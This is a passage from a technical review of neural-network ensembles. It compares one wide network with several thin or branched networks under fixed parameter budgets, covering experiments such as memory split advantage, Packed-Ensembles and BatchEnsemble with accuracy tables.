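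| Design | One network (%) | Ten trained separately and averaged (%) | Sum trained jointly (%) | One network after distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4 | 81.1 | 73.2 | 79.0 |
| ResNet-34-2 | 77.0 | 81.5 | 73.0 | 79.2 |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 81.8 (four networks) | 83.8 |

For the two narrower designs, the jointly trained networks did worse than a single network, so they kept a negative share of the gain. For ResNet-28-10 they kept about 10% of it, though memory limits allowed only four networks in the sum. The loss on a training image depends only on the sum of the networks, so once that sum is confidently right, the loss does little to make any of them learn another feature.

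Models with fixed features gave the opposite result. On CIFAR-10, one such model reached 69.2% accuracy, an average of ten reached 73.3%, and the same ten trained jointly reached 74.7%. Joint training beat averaging in every fixed-feature comparison that Allen-Zhu and Li could run. This agrees with the no-free-lunch theorem, because fixed-feature models trained jointly amount to one large model with all the features.

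Distillation gave a single ResNet-28-2 about 56% of the ensemble's gain and a single ResNet-28-10 about 72%, but it generally gave fixed-feature models little or nothing. In the multi-view account, the ensemble's probabilities carry information that the labels lack. For example, a car whose headlights look slightly like cat's eyes gets a small probability of being a cat, and a network can reproduce that probability only if it has learned the headlight feature. This is encouraging for single-model ensembles, because a single network evidently has the capacity to learn much of what an ensemble learns, even though ordinary training on labels doesn't achieve this.

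The table is weaker evidence against large single networks. A ResNet-28-10 is five times as wide as a ResNet-28-2 and has about 25 times as many weights, or two and a half times as many as ten ResNet-28-2s together. It scored 81.5%, against 81.1% for those ten averaged and 73.2% for the ten trained jointly. A jointly trained sum of narrow networks is therefore a poor substitute for one wide network. In the theorem, extra width doesn't help a single network at all, but widening the ResNet-28 raised its score by five points.

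### How far the theories fit trained networks

Random-feature theory fits networks best in the "lazy" regime, where the hidden layers barely change during training. In the "rich" regime, the hidden layers adapt to the task. Ruben and colleagues trained real networks in both regimes, scaling the outputs and learning rates so that networks of every width learned features equally strongly. Without this scaling, the single wide network and the narrower ensemble members would have differed in feature learning as well as size.

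On CIFAR-10 they divided a small convolutional network of about 350,000 weights and a ResNet-18 of about 30 million. In both cases accuracy fell with every division when they tuned both the strength of feature learning and the weight decay, which penalises large weights much as λ does. When they tuned only the weight decay, three members beat two in one case. Language models trained on web text gave the same ranking after 5,000 steps, with one large model ahead. So learned features alone do not make division worthwhile, at least at these sizes, and the multi-view theorem probably overstates what separate training can achieve with a fixed number of parameters.

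Few comparisons tune both settings for every number of members. In the random-feature simulations, ensembles stayed close to the best achievable error over a wider range of λ than the single model did. An ensemble can therefore outperform a single large model at a default setting, even though the large model would beat it if well tuned. This is an advantage for anyone who can't do the tuning, but it is little evidence of which design is better when both are well tuned.

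Results from training on repeated data are harder to reconcile with the theorem. Random-feature regression is solved exactly, so the number of passes over the examples doesn't matter. Networks approach their solution gradually and can memorise examples that are repeated many times. Ruben and colleagues trained their language models on new text at every step. Kim and colleagues instead reused a limited amount of text and concluded that, at large enough sizes, two models of 300 million weights are a better use of the budget than one of 600 million. Three of their models together did better than they expected a single regularised model of any size to do. They point to the multi-view argument as an explanation.

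According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), Zhang and Bottou found in 2023 that a large network and an ensemble of narrower networks with the same number of weights in total performed similarly on test data resembling the training data.

Chirkova and colleagues proposed that whether dividing the parameters helps depends on how many there are. A small network improves so quickly with size that dividing it hurts performance, but a very large one has almost stopped improving, while averaging still helps. For random features with a tuned penalty, the no-free-lunch theorem rules out division beating a single network at any budget. Under the multi-view argument, division could do better above some budget, because beyond a certain size extra width may no longer supply the features that a single training run has missed.

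## Experiments on image classifiers: one wide network or several thin ones

In 2020 and 2021, several groups divided a fixed number of weights among separately trained image classifiers and compared their averaged predictions with those of one wide network. Most found that the thin networks together did better once the total number of weights was large enough. The no-free-lunch theorem predicts the opposite for models with fixed features. Later work suggests that part of this advantage came from short training, weak regularisation and repeated use of the same images.

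### One budget divided sixteen ways

Chirkova and colleagues named the effect the *memory split advantage*. A budget shows it if dividing the weights among several networks works better than putting them all in one. They tested VGG-16, a plain stack of layers, and WideResNet-28, whose 28 layers include shortcuts that carry a block's input past it, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also tested a Transformer, the usual design for language tasks, on translation from German to English. At their usual sizes, the three networks have 15.3, 36.8 and 39.5 million weights respectively. For the image classifiers, the budgets went up to about eight times the usual size, and the members differed from the single network only in width.

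They ran the whole experiment twice. The first time, every network had the same settings and no regularisation: no weight decay, no dropout (switching off random units during training) and no randomly cropped or mirrored images. The second time, they searched for the best settings for each network size on 5,000 held-out training images, then retrained on all 50,000. Most results are averages of three to five runs, but they trained some of the largest ensembles only once.

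Their clearest example is the usual WideResNet budget on CIFAR-100, with tuned settings:

| | One network | Sixteen networks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights per network | 36.8 million | 2.3 million |
| Channels in the three groups of layers | 160, 320, 640 | 40, 80, 160 |
| Total weights | 36.8 million | 36.8 million |
| Test accuracy | 80.60% | 82.52% |

Together the thin networks make 192 fewer mistakes on the 10,000 test images, a reduction of about 10%. Allen-Zhu and Li gained 3.2 percentage points by averaging ten full-size networks of the same depth and width. Splitting gained 1.9 points, about 60% as much, without adding any weights. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained their networks differently.

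The advantage of splitting appeared at every budget except a few of the smallest. It held for all three designs at their usual size, and in most cases at budgets several times smaller. As the budget grew, the best split used more and larger networks, though their size eventually levelled off. WideResNet began to benefit from splitting at much smaller budgets than VGG did.

For the image classifiers, tuning shifted the best split towards fewer, larger networks. Chirkova and colleagues attribute this to regularisation, which helps large networks most. They repeated the WideResNet test on CIFAR-100 with a more careful search for settings, and the advantage of splitting remained. It also held for log loss after temperature scaling, at the same budgets where it held for accuracy, so it isn't just a correction of overconfident probabilities.

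### Power laws in the number and size of networks

Lobacheva and colleagues measured how log loss changes with the number of networks and with their size. They used the same image designs and datasets, tuned the settings for each size and applied temperature scaling. Both relationships closely fit a power law,

loss = *c* + *b* × *m* to the power *a*

where *m* is the number of networks or the number of weights, *c* is the loss that the curve approaches as *m* grows, and *a* is negative.

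For the number of networks, *a* is slightly above −1, so doubling the ensemble roughly halves the loss that further averaging could still remove. This is close to what theory predicts. Suppose that, for a given image, the probability that a randomly initialised and trained network gives the correct label has mean μ and variance σ². The average over *n* networks has the same mean but a variance of σ²/*n*. Expanding the logarithm around μ gives

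expected log loss ≈ −log μ + σ²/(2μ²*n*)

With μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.2, this is 0.57 for one network, 0.52 for four and 0.51 for infinitely many.

The exponent *a* is close to −0.5 for the number of weights in a single network. Doubling the width, which quadruples the number of weights, therefore roughly halves the gap between the network's loss and that of an infinitely wide one.

A simple model that combines the two laws shows why large budgets favour splitting. Let *h* be this gap for one network that has the whole budget. Each of *n* members has 1/*n* of the weights, so its gap is *h*√*n*. Let *b* be the most that averaging can remove, and assume it is the same for networks of every size. The ensemble's loss, relative to one infinitely wide network, is then

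*h*√*n* − *b*(1 − 1/*n*)

As an illustration, let *b* = 0.10 and *h* = 0.05. With a budget sixteen times as large, *h* falls to 0.0125.

| Networks | Relative loss, original budget | Relative loss, budget 16 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.021 | −0.032 |
| 4 | 0.025 | −0.050 |
| 8 | 0.054 | −0.052 |
| 16 | 0.106 | −0.044 |

With the original budget, two networks do best and eight do worse than one. With the larger budget, eight do best and even sixteen easily beat one. A negative value means that the ensemble does better than a single network of any width could. Kim and colleagues estimated that this was the case for three language models.

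In this model the best member size keeps growing with the budget, but in the experiments it levelled off. One reason may be that *b* is not constant. Lobacheva and colleagues found that very wide WideResNets gained less from averaging, and that even the estimated loss of an infinite ensemble began to rise as its members got wider. They suspected too little regularisation, since the effect was stronger when they turned regularisation off. Wide networks may also make more similar predictions, which would leave less to gain from averaging.

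The power laws are regular enough to predict the best split. Lobacheva and colleagues trained six networks of each size, measured the loss of ensembles of one to four networks, and extrapolated to larger ensembles. The predicted split was usually either the best one or the one next to it, whose loss was negligibly higher.

Splitting a network makes training slower, especially when the members are small. With 61 million weights in total, one pass through the training images took 42 seconds for a single VGG and 64 seconds for four smaller ones trained in turn. With the usual 15.3 million weights, a single network took 16 seconds, while eight small ones would take 62.

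### Where ensembles begin to win

Kondratyuk and colleagues found a similar crossover when they matched the amount of computation instead of the number of weights. On ImageNet they used EfficientNets, a family of networks whose width, depth and image resolution increase together from b0 upwards. Ensembles of b0 networks were much less accurate than a single b1 for the same amount of computation. But two b3 networks were more accurate than one b4 and needed less computation. On CIFAR-10, the best ensembles had two to four members, and beyond that it was better to use a wider network than to add members.

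Kondratyuk and colleagues trained the EfficientNets without the strong image augmentation of the original design, to see the effects of overfitting more clearly. This probably put the largest single networks at a disadvantage. *Wisdom of Committees* offers a related explanation for its own crossover on ImageNet: a large model's error comes mostly from variance, which averaging reduces, while a small model has more bias.

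Kondratyuk and colleagues also searched for a separate design for each member to make the members differ more, but ensembles that used the single best design for every member did better.

In *More or Less*, Wasay and Idreos (2021) matched the total number of weights and also found that ensembles were more accurate over a wide range of sizes. Their experiments, summarised in AI-Scholar's *When And How Should CNN Ensembles Be Used?*, covered four families of networks and five datasets, from photographed house numbers to a low-resolution version of ImageNet. The ensembles overtook the single network at about 1 to 1.5 million weights, provided that training had run long enough, which took less than half the full schedule. A standard WideResNet-28-10 has at least 24 times that many weights.

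This threshold was lower for more complex datasets and higher for ensembles with more members. The increase with ensemble size follows from the power laws, because adding members makes each one smaller. The decrease with dataset complexity is more surprising, because in random-feature theory dividing the features hurts performance more on hard tasks. This may be because some of the harder datasets have few images per class. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many per class as CIFAR-10, so networks trained on it may overfit in more varied ways and leave more error for averaging to remove.

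Wasay and Idreos also compared two ways of making the members smaller, by reducing either their width or their depth. The narrow, full-depth networks were more accurate overall than the shallow, full-width ones, but took about twice as long per pass through the data. According to AI-Scholar, ensembles reached the single network's accuracy 1.2 to 5 times faster because they needed fewer passes.

### Longer training and better regularisation

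Deng and Shi (2021), in *Ensembling With a Fixed Parameter Budget*, questioned how general the advantage is. In their account, splitting raises squared bias because each network is smaller (the *shrinkage cost*) and lowers variance through averaging (the *ensemble gain*). Splitting helps only when the gain exceeds the cost, and longer training can change both.

The CIFAR-10 experiments compared one network with two of half the size. The networks were ResNet-18s, with up to about 11.5 million weights, and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with up to about 9.8 million. At least 16 networks of each size were trained, all without weight decay.

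After 200 passes through the data, two small ResNets beat one large one at every budget. After 1,000 passes, the advantage was smaller. It remained at full size but disappeared at the smallest budgets. The same pattern held for vision transformers after 1,000 and 5,000 passes, and for ResNets that estimated where a person was looking from photographs of the eyes.

Deng and Shi conclude that the advantage of several thin networks exists mainly when training is short. This is too strong for their largest networks, where the advantage persisted with five times as much training. But Chirkova and colleagues also trained their image classifiers for 200 passes, so their results at small budgets may depend on when they stopped training.

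Deng and Shi also compared splitting with a ridge penalty in a random-feature model. With as many features as training examples and almost no penalty, a single model did very badly. The best split reduced its squared error to 0.20, but a single model with the best penalty reached 0.17. With ten times as many features, the error was 0.12 for the best split and 0.11 for the best penalty. Splitting thus never did better than the best penalty, which is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem.

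### Wide networks trained on fresh data

All the image experiments above trained on the same images many times. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, mostly trained on fresh data. They made one pass through a CIFAR-like collection of five million images and one through a collection of Wikipedia text. For ImageNet, they made a few passes and heavily augmented the images. They also scaled the networks so that networks of every width learned features equally strongly.

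Vyas and colleagues tested whether an average of many narrow networks performs as well as one wide network, without matching the total number of weights. Averaging helped the narrow networks, but most of their disadvantage remained, and a single wider network did better than a large ensemble of them. Vyas and colleagues call the remaining gap the *bias of narrower width*.

The gap was larger for harder tasks. On the five million small images, networks 128 channels wide behaved almost like much wider ones, so neither more width nor averaging helped much. Networks needed a width of about 512 to reach this point on ImageNet, and about 4,000 on the text.

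Vyas and colleagues attribute the gap to how quickly networks learn different patterns in the data. In their analysis of a small network with nearly fixed features, narrower versions had to learn more of the task through patterns that are learned slowly. All the narrow networks lagged behind in the same way, so averaging them could not remove the shared error. Trained ResNets showed a similar but slight effect.

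Their measurements also show that the CIFAR power laws do not apply unchanged to other datasets. A loss gap that falls as the inverse square root of the number of weights is inversely proportional to width, which means an exponent of −1. On ImageNet and the Wikipedia text, the training loss also followed a power law in width, but the exponent differed between the tasks and was clearly different from −1 in both. The best split for one dataset may therefore be poor for another.

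In one exception, some ensembles of narrow networks did better than ensembles of wider ones. This happened when Vyas and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on 50,000 images, half of them with noisy labels. They suspect that it can happen only when networks see the same data repeatedly.

### Why one large network did not always win

The choice of measure explains little of the disagreement with theory. The no-free-lunch theorem concerns squared error, but Chirkova and colleagues found the memory split advantage in both accuracy and corrected log loss. Ruben and colleagues, however, found that splitting reduced accuracy in real networks.

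Tuning probably matters more. Chirkova and colleagues tuned the learning rate and regularisation, but did not control how strongly each network learned features. Vyas and colleagues explain that, under standard scaling, feature learning disappears as the width goes to infinity. The wide single networks may therefore have been at a disadvantage. When Ruben and colleagues also tuned the strength of feature learning, a single ResNet-18 did best. Their test used CIFAR-10, so it doesn't show whether tuning would also remove the 1.9-point gain on CIFAR-100.

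The effect of splitting a network also depends on the amount of training data. In *Multi-Narrow Transformation as a Single-Model Ensemble*, Hasegawa and Tanaka (2026) split a ResNet-18 into independent paths, keeping the total size roughly equal, but trained the paths together on their average prediction. With all 500 training images per CIFAR-100 class, accuracy was 72.5% for the unsplit network, 73.3% for four paths and 67.0% for 1,024. The small gain from four paths may be noise, since the unsplit network scored 73.9% in another of their tests. With only 50 images per class, 1,024 paths raised accuracy from 27.7% to 41.5%.

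Poor tuning of the single network does not seem to explain the gain from splitting when data are scarce. With five images per class, Hasegawa and Tanaka tried two training algorithms and a range of learning rates and weight decays for both designs. The best unsplit network reached 11.0% accuracy, and the best network split into 1,024 paths reached 17.1%.

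## Experiments on branches with their own weights inside one network

In most of the experiments above, the thin networks were trained one at a time. As branches of a single network, they can share early layers, train together and run in one pass. On small images, such a network is often as accurate as a deep ensemble with several times as many weights, although weak baselines and extra training methods explain part of this. On ImageNet and in vision transformers, branches usually keep much less of a deep ensemble's gain.

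### Shared early layers

The first layers of an image classifier detect simple patterns such as edges, and these patterns vary little from one trained network to another. In *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015), Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues therefore proposed *TreeNets*, whose members share the first layers and have separate weights after that. An image passes through the shared layers once, each branch makes its own prediction, and the network averages the predictions. In training, each branch has its own loss, and the shared weights are updated using the sum of the branches' gradients.

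One of their tests on ImageNet used a close relative of AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three dense ones. They gave it five branches and varied the point where the branches separate:

| Shared layers | Accuracy (%) | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (five separate networks) | 59.5 | 100% |
| First convolutional layer | 59.6 | 106% |
| First two | 59.3 | 94% |
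| First three | 58.4 | 60% |
| First four | 57.7 | 35% |
| All five | 55.3 | −57% |
| Every layer (one ordinary network) | 56.8 | 0% |

Sharing one or two layers made no clear difference, since the separate networks' accuracy varied by about 0.45 points between trials. The five convolutional layers hold only about 4% of this design's weights, so the version that shared all five had nearly five times as many weights as one ordinary network, but it performed worse. Accuracy depended far more on where the network split than on how many weights sharing saved.

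In a second design, with four branches, TreeNets reached 65.5% to 65.7% regardless of where the branches split, compared with 64.1% for an ensemble of separate networks and 58.9% for a single network. Each branch alone was also two to three percentage points more accurate than a separately trained network. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning from several branches at once improves the shared layers. The gradients from the four branches may also add up, which would change the shared weights in larger steps, as a higher learning rate would. Lee and colleagues did not test this by training a separate network with a higher learning rate in its early layers.

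The branched networks in these comparisons have more weights than a single network, because every branch keeps its full width. The best TreeNet of the second design had only 7% fewer weights than the separate networks. A newer TreeNet did not outperform separate networks. *Low-Cost Self-Ensembles Based on Multi-Branch Transformation and Grouped Convolution* (Lee and Lee, 2024) tested a three-branch version based on WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100. It reached 82.5% accuracy, against 81.6% for one network and 83.5% for three separate ones. It kept 47% of the deep ensemble's gain with 84% of its weights.

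### Parallel branches trained together

Dutt, Pellerin and Quénot (2017), in *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks*, did without shared layers. Their *coupled ensembles* are complete networks placed side by side and trained at the same time on one loss. They used DenseNet, a design in which each layer adds a fixed number of channels to those it receives from earlier layers. On CIFAR-100, with the usual cropped and mirrored training images, they compared:

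| Design | Weights (millions) | Error (%) | Prediction time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network: 100 layers, 12 new channels each | 0.80 | 22.87 | 0.5 |
| Four of these as branches, trained together | 3.20 | 17.61 | 2.0 |
| Four of these, trained separately | 3.20 | 18.42 | 2.0 |
| One deeper network: 220 layers, 12 new channels each | 3.15 | 20.01 | 1.5 |
| One wider network: 100 layers, 25 new channels each | 3.34 | 20.61 | 0.8 |

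The four branches did better when trained together than separately, with the same number of weights in both cases. Their gain over the small network in the first row was 118% of the deep ensemble's.

The branches' advantage over one large network is smaller than it appears in the table. In another test by Dutt and colleagues, a single network with 130 layers and 3.4 million weights had an error of 19.03%, which reduces the branches' lead from 2.4 percentage points to 1.4. They used the original DenseNet settings throughout, and their single networks did not improve steadily with size. One with 13 million weights had an error of 20.03%, worse than the one with 3.4 million. Better settings for the large networks might have narrowed the lead further.

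The lead over separate training needs a different explanation, because the loss doesn't make the branches cooperate. As Dutt and colleagues describe it, training averages the branches' log probabilities and takes the negative of the result for the correct label. If branch *i* gives that label a probability of *p*ᵢ, the loss for *K* branches is

−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*_K)/*K*

This is the mean of the branches' own log losses. The updates to a branch's weights therefore depend only on that branch's predictions, so the branches cannot learn to complement each other in the way the paper proposes. The paper also lists averaging the branches' losses as a separate method, with an error of 18.21%. The two methods are mathematically identical, so the 0.6-point difference in error must come from chance or from a detail of the implementation.

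Both versions still beat separate training by 0.2 to 1.4 points, with two branches as well as with four. Regularisation may be the reason. Dividing the loss by four makes each branch's gradient a quarter as large but leaves the weight decay unchanged. For plain gradient descent, this is the same as training each network separately with a quarter of the learning rate and four times the weight decay. If that explains the lead, separate networks trained with those settings would do equally well.

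Dutt and colleagues also tried a loss on the branches' combined prediction, averaging their raw scores before converting them to probabilities. The error was 22.55%, hardly better than with the small network alone. This version kept only 7% of the gain, close to the 10% that Allen-Zhu and Li found when they trained a sum of four wide networks.

### Grouped convolution and Packed-Ensembles

Thin branches are slow to run one after another. *Grouped convolution* runs them all at once, as a single layer whose channels are split into groups that take no input from one another. *Packed-Ensembles*, by Laurent and colleagues, keeps the groups separate through every layer, so each group is an independent member. Every member gets the same image, and the network averages their probabilities.

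As explained above, widening a layer by a factor α and then splitting it into *K* groups gives it α²/*K* times its original number of weights. To make the network smaller still, the designer can divide each member's channels again into γ subgroups, which lowers the ratio to

α²/(*K*γ)

With four members and α = 2, each member is half as wide as the original network. The ensemble would then have as many weights as the original network if γ = 1, and half as many if γ = 2. The saving is smaller in practice, because some layers have no subgroups and each subgroup must have at least 64 channels. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the ensemble with γ = 2 has 15.6 million weights, which is 66% of the original network's 23.7 million.

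In the table below, every ensemble has four members, and the first three rows are averages of five runs.

| Dataset and network | One network (%) | Packed-Ensemble (%) | Deep ensemble (%) | Share of the gain kept | Packed weights relative to one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.1 | 76.4 | 78.2 | 42% | 74% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 78.3 | 81.2 | 80.9 | 112% | 66% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 80.3 | 83.9 | 82.5 | 164% | 100% |
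| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 77.8 | 77.9 | 79.2 | 7% | 231% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 at four times the width | 80.2 | 81.3 | 82.1 | 58% | 102% |

On CIFAR-100 the packed network has about as many weights as the ordinary one or fewer, so extra weights can't explain the improvement. But on ImageNet it had 2.3 times the weights of the standard ResNet-50, because Laurent and colleagues used α = 3 to give the members enough capacity. The packed network was only 0.1 points better, and a single network of that larger size might well have beaten it.

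On both datasets, larger networks kept more of the gain. A test of what makes the members differ helps to explain this. When Laurent and colleagues removed every source of randomness, all four members were identical, so the ensemble was only as good as one thin member. With ResNet-18, that member scored 71.7%, 3.4 points less than the full-size network, and making the members differ added 4.6 points. With ResNet-50, the thin member was only 0.7 points worse than the full-size network, and making the members differ added about 3.5. The larger network therefore lost much less accuracy from having thin members, while averaging still helped nearly as much.

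The members see the same images in the same order. Even when they also had the same starting weights, tiny rounding differences in the processor's parallel arithmetic were enough to make them differ. With ResNet-50, these rounding differences alone gave 80.9% accuracy, against 81.1% when the starting weights and the order of the images differed too.

Two of the shares above 100% need caution. With ResNet-50, the packed network beat the deep ensemble by 0.3 points, but the deep ensemble's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.43 points between runs. Laurent and colleagues also tested α = 4, where every member has full width and the packed network is as large as a deep ensemble. It reached 81.8%, about a point more than the deep ensemble. The half-width version kept about 83% of the α = 4 network's gain. One difference between the packed networks and the deep ensemble is that Laurent and colleagues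 chose the best point in training for each packed network as a whole, but for each member of the deep ensemble individually.

The WideResNet comparison has weak baselines. Laurent and colleagues could not reproduce the published accuracy of this design, so they trained all the models with stronger data augmentation. Even then, their single network reached only 80.3% and their deep ensemble of four reached 82.5%. Lee and Lee got 81.6% from one network and 83.5% from three without the stronger augmentation.

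### Calibration, shifted images and speed

Packed-Ensembles also improved the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-100. With ResNet-18, log loss fell from 1.016 to 0.858, which is 73% of the deep ensemble's gain, and expected calibration error fell from 0.093 to 0.041. With ResNet-50, log loss fell from 0.905 to 0.703, slightly below the deep ensemble's 0.713.

In other tests, averaging made calibration worse. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, expected calibration error was 0.121 for a single network, 0.180 for the packed network and 0.233 for the deep ensemble. Training included blended images, which tend to make networks underconfident, and averaging lowers their confidence further. The same probably happened with WideResNet on CIFAR-100, where the deep ensemble's error was 0.229. Laurent and colleagues did not apply temperature scaling, which should correct most of the underconfidence, so their log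 losses are not a reliable basis for ranking the methods.

They measured robustness on CIFAR-100-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-100, and on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet's objects. On CIFAR-100-C the packed network had the highest accuracy and the lowest calibration error. On ImageNet-R it kept little of the deep ensemble's accuracy gain:

| ImageNet-R | One network | Packed-Ensemble | Deep ensemble | Share of the gain kept |
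|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, accuracy (%) | 23.5 | 23.8 | 24.9 | 21% |
| ResNet-50, log loss | 5.187 | 4.978 | 4.879 | 68% |
| Four times the width, accuracy (%) | 26.0 | 26.6 | 28.2 | 27% |
| Four times the width, log loss | 5.190 | 4.848 | 4.789 | 85% |

With the wider network, the packed version kept 58% of the accuracy gain on ordinary ImageNet images but only 27% on these. The shares kept for log loss were higher, which may be partly because wrong answers became less confident, an effect that temperature scaling could also produce.

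How much time grouping saves depends on the numerical precision. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with α = 2 and γ = 1, Laurent and colleagues measured these times on one graphics processor:

| Design | Seconds per training pass, 32-bit | Seconds per training pass, 16-bit | Images predicted per second, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 37 | 22 | 5,718 |
| Packed-Ensemble | 180 | 51 | 3,406 |
| Deep ensemble | 145 | 85 | 1,609 |

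At 32-bit precision, the packed network took longer to train than four full-size networks. At 16-bit precision it was faster than the deep ensemble, but took 2.3 times as long to train and 1.7 times as long to make predictions as one network.

Grouping is also useful in ordinary networks such as ResNeXt, which uses groups within each block and then mixes their outputs. To check whether grouping alone explained their results, Laurent and colleagues trained a ResNeXt-50 of about the same size on CIFAR-10. It reached 90.4% accuracy, against 96.0% for the packed network. This is weak evidence, because the ResNeXt-50 was probably poorly trained. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 95.1%, and Dutt and colleagues cite larger ResNeXt networks that reached about 96.4%.

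### Branches that learn from their average

Lee and Lee keep the first one or two stages of a network shared and divide the rest into three branches, each narrower by a factor of √3 so that the total size stays the same. The first branch uses ordinary convolutions, the second uses grouped convolutions with two groups, and the third uses three groups. Lee and Lee widen the grouped branches to make up for the weights that grouping removes.

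The branches also learn from each other through distillation. Each one has a loss for the correct label and a second loss for differing from the average prediction of all three. On CIFAR-100, averaged over three runs, the accuracies were:

| Network | One network (%) | Three branches (%) | Three separate networks (%) | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.1 | 82.0 | 81.6 | 116% |
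| ResNet-34 | 80.0 | 82.9 | 82.5 | 116% |
| DenseNet-169 | 80.8 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 95% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 81.6 | 84.3 | 83.5 | 142% |

The branched networks had at most 3% more weights than the ordinary ones. However, they were trained with distillation, while the single networks and deep ensembles were not. In tests by Allen-Zhu and Li, distillation alone gave one network much of an ensemble's gain. Lee and Lee report that their branches did worse without distillation, both individually and as an ensemble. A deep ensemble whose members also learned from their average would show how much of the result comes from the branches.

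On ImageNet the gain was again small. A ResNet-50 with two branches reached 77.9%, against 77.7% for one network and 78.9% for two. It kept 17% of the gain and had 39.9 million weights rather than 25.6 million. (The paper's ImageNet table has the columns for weights and arithmetic the wrong way round.)

### Packing transformers and small networks

Packed-Ensembles have done worse in vision transformers. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (Gabetni, Curci and colleagues, 2025) compared several designs on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. Most of the models trained first on a larger version of ImageNet and then on the target dataset. On ImageNet, the packed version reached 79.2% accuracy, against 80.7% for one network and 82.2% for a deep ensemble of three. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 90.6%, 92.2% and 93.5%. The packed version's share of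 the deep ensemble's gain over one network was about −95% on ImageNet and −111% on CIFAR-100.

Poor implementation is unlikely to be the reason, since Gianni Franchi co-wrote both this paper and the original Packed-Ensembles paper. The amount of training data may matter more. Vyas and colleagues found that narrow networks trained on plentiful data share errors that averaging cannot remove, and thin transformer branches may have the same problem.

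Gabetni and colleagues build their *Hydra Ensembles* from three copies of one trained transformer instead of training thin members from scratch. In the ImageNet test, they remove a different third of the attention heads (the parts that combine information from different places in the image) from each copy. They then train the copies further, put the remaining heads side by side in one network and average most of the other weights. The better of their two versions reached 81.2% accuracy on ImageNet, achieving 35% of the gain, and took only 7% longer to run than one network. But its log loss was 0.75, worse than the single network's 0.71, and on CIFAR-100 neither version was more accurate than one network.

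Networks for tabular data are often so small that there is no need to divide a fixed number of weights among them. *TabPack* (Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and colleagues, 2026) trains tens or hundreds of small networks side by side, each with a randomly chosen width, depth and learning rate. After every pass through the data, it selects the combination of networks that does best on held-out examples. On 17 datasets, the default version performed about as well as earlier methods that had been extensively tuned. The varied settings mainly removed the need for tuning, and did little to improve the ensemble by making its members more different. Training the networks together saves time rather than weights, so the results do not show whether several thin networks are better than one wide one.

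### How many branches fit

With a fixed budget, every added branch makes the others thinner. Dutt and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-100 with about 0.8 million weights in total, reducing the depth of the branches as well as their width. These are the best results they found for each number of branches:

| Branches | Average error of one branch (%) | Error of the ensemble (%) | Reduction from averaging (points) |
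|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.9 | 22.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 25.6 | 21.7 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 26.7 | 21.1 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 6.2 |
| 6 | 30.7 | 23.1 | 7.6 |
| 8 | 31.5 | 24.4 | 7.1 |

When the number of branches increases from three to eight, the error of a single branch rises by 4.9 points, but the reduction in error from averaging grows by only 1.5 points. The ensemble is already slightly worse than one ordinary network at six branches.

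A larger network has room for more branches. Networks with about 25 million weights had errors of 16.2% with three branches, 15.7% with four, 15.8% with six and 16.0% with eight. The single network's error was 18.2%, or 17.2% in the original DenseNet paper. Lee and Lee found three or four branches were best for a WideResNet with 37 million weights, so the best number does not depend on size alone. In searches with the Single Architecture Ensemble, a 2024 framework for choosing how to fit several predictors into one network, no single configuration was best for every task either.

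More branches may be worthwhile when training data are scarce. In *RRR-Net*, Sun, Guyon and colleagues (2023) cut a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet from 51 blocks to five, leaving about 9 million weights. They kept the first three blocks as a fixed, shared base and divided the last two into branches without increasing the total size. On a set of photographed characters with 15 training images per class, they tried between one and 128 branches. Eight gave the lowest error, though similar numbers of branches did almost as well.

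Sun and colleagues then used eight branches on 40 other datasets, each with 20 classes and 20 training images per class. The average error was 35.5%, compared with 40.3% for the undivided five-block network and 35.8% for the full ResNet-152 with only its last layer retrained. Dropout lowered the undivided network's error only to 39.9%. Keeping the first three blocks fixed may also have helped, because training all the layers on 400 images can easily cause overfitting. They did not train a deep ensemble, so we don't know how much of its gain the eight branches kept.

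## Experiments on members that share weights

Each branch in the last section had at least some layers of its own. In the designs below, all members share most of their weights, so it is harder to make them different enough for averaging to help. On images, some of these designs have come close to a deep ensemble, while others have done no better than a single network. On tabular data, weight sharing has outperformed training the members separately.

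### BatchEnsemble

In a BatchEnsemble, all members use the same weight matrix *W* in each layer. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, give each member *i* two short lists of its own: *r*ᵢ, with one number per input, and *s*ᵢ, with one number per output. The member's weight matrix is

*W*ᵢ = *W* ∘ (*r*ᵢ*s*ᵢᵀ)

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. If the shared weight between an input and an output is 0.5, and a member's numbers for them are −1 and 2, then its own weight is −1. The matrix *r*ᵢ*s*ᵢᵀ has rank one, which means that its rows are all multiples of one another. The computer never has to build *W*ᵢ. It can multiply the inputs by *r*ᵢ, apply *W*, and multiply the outputs by *s*ᵢ.

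A layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs has 1,048,576 shared weights, and each member adds 2 × 1,024 = 2,048. Four members therefore have 1,056,768 weights in total, 0.8% more than one ordinary layer, while four separate layers have 4,194,304. For a complete ResNet-32 with four members, Wen and colleagues report an increase of 10%.

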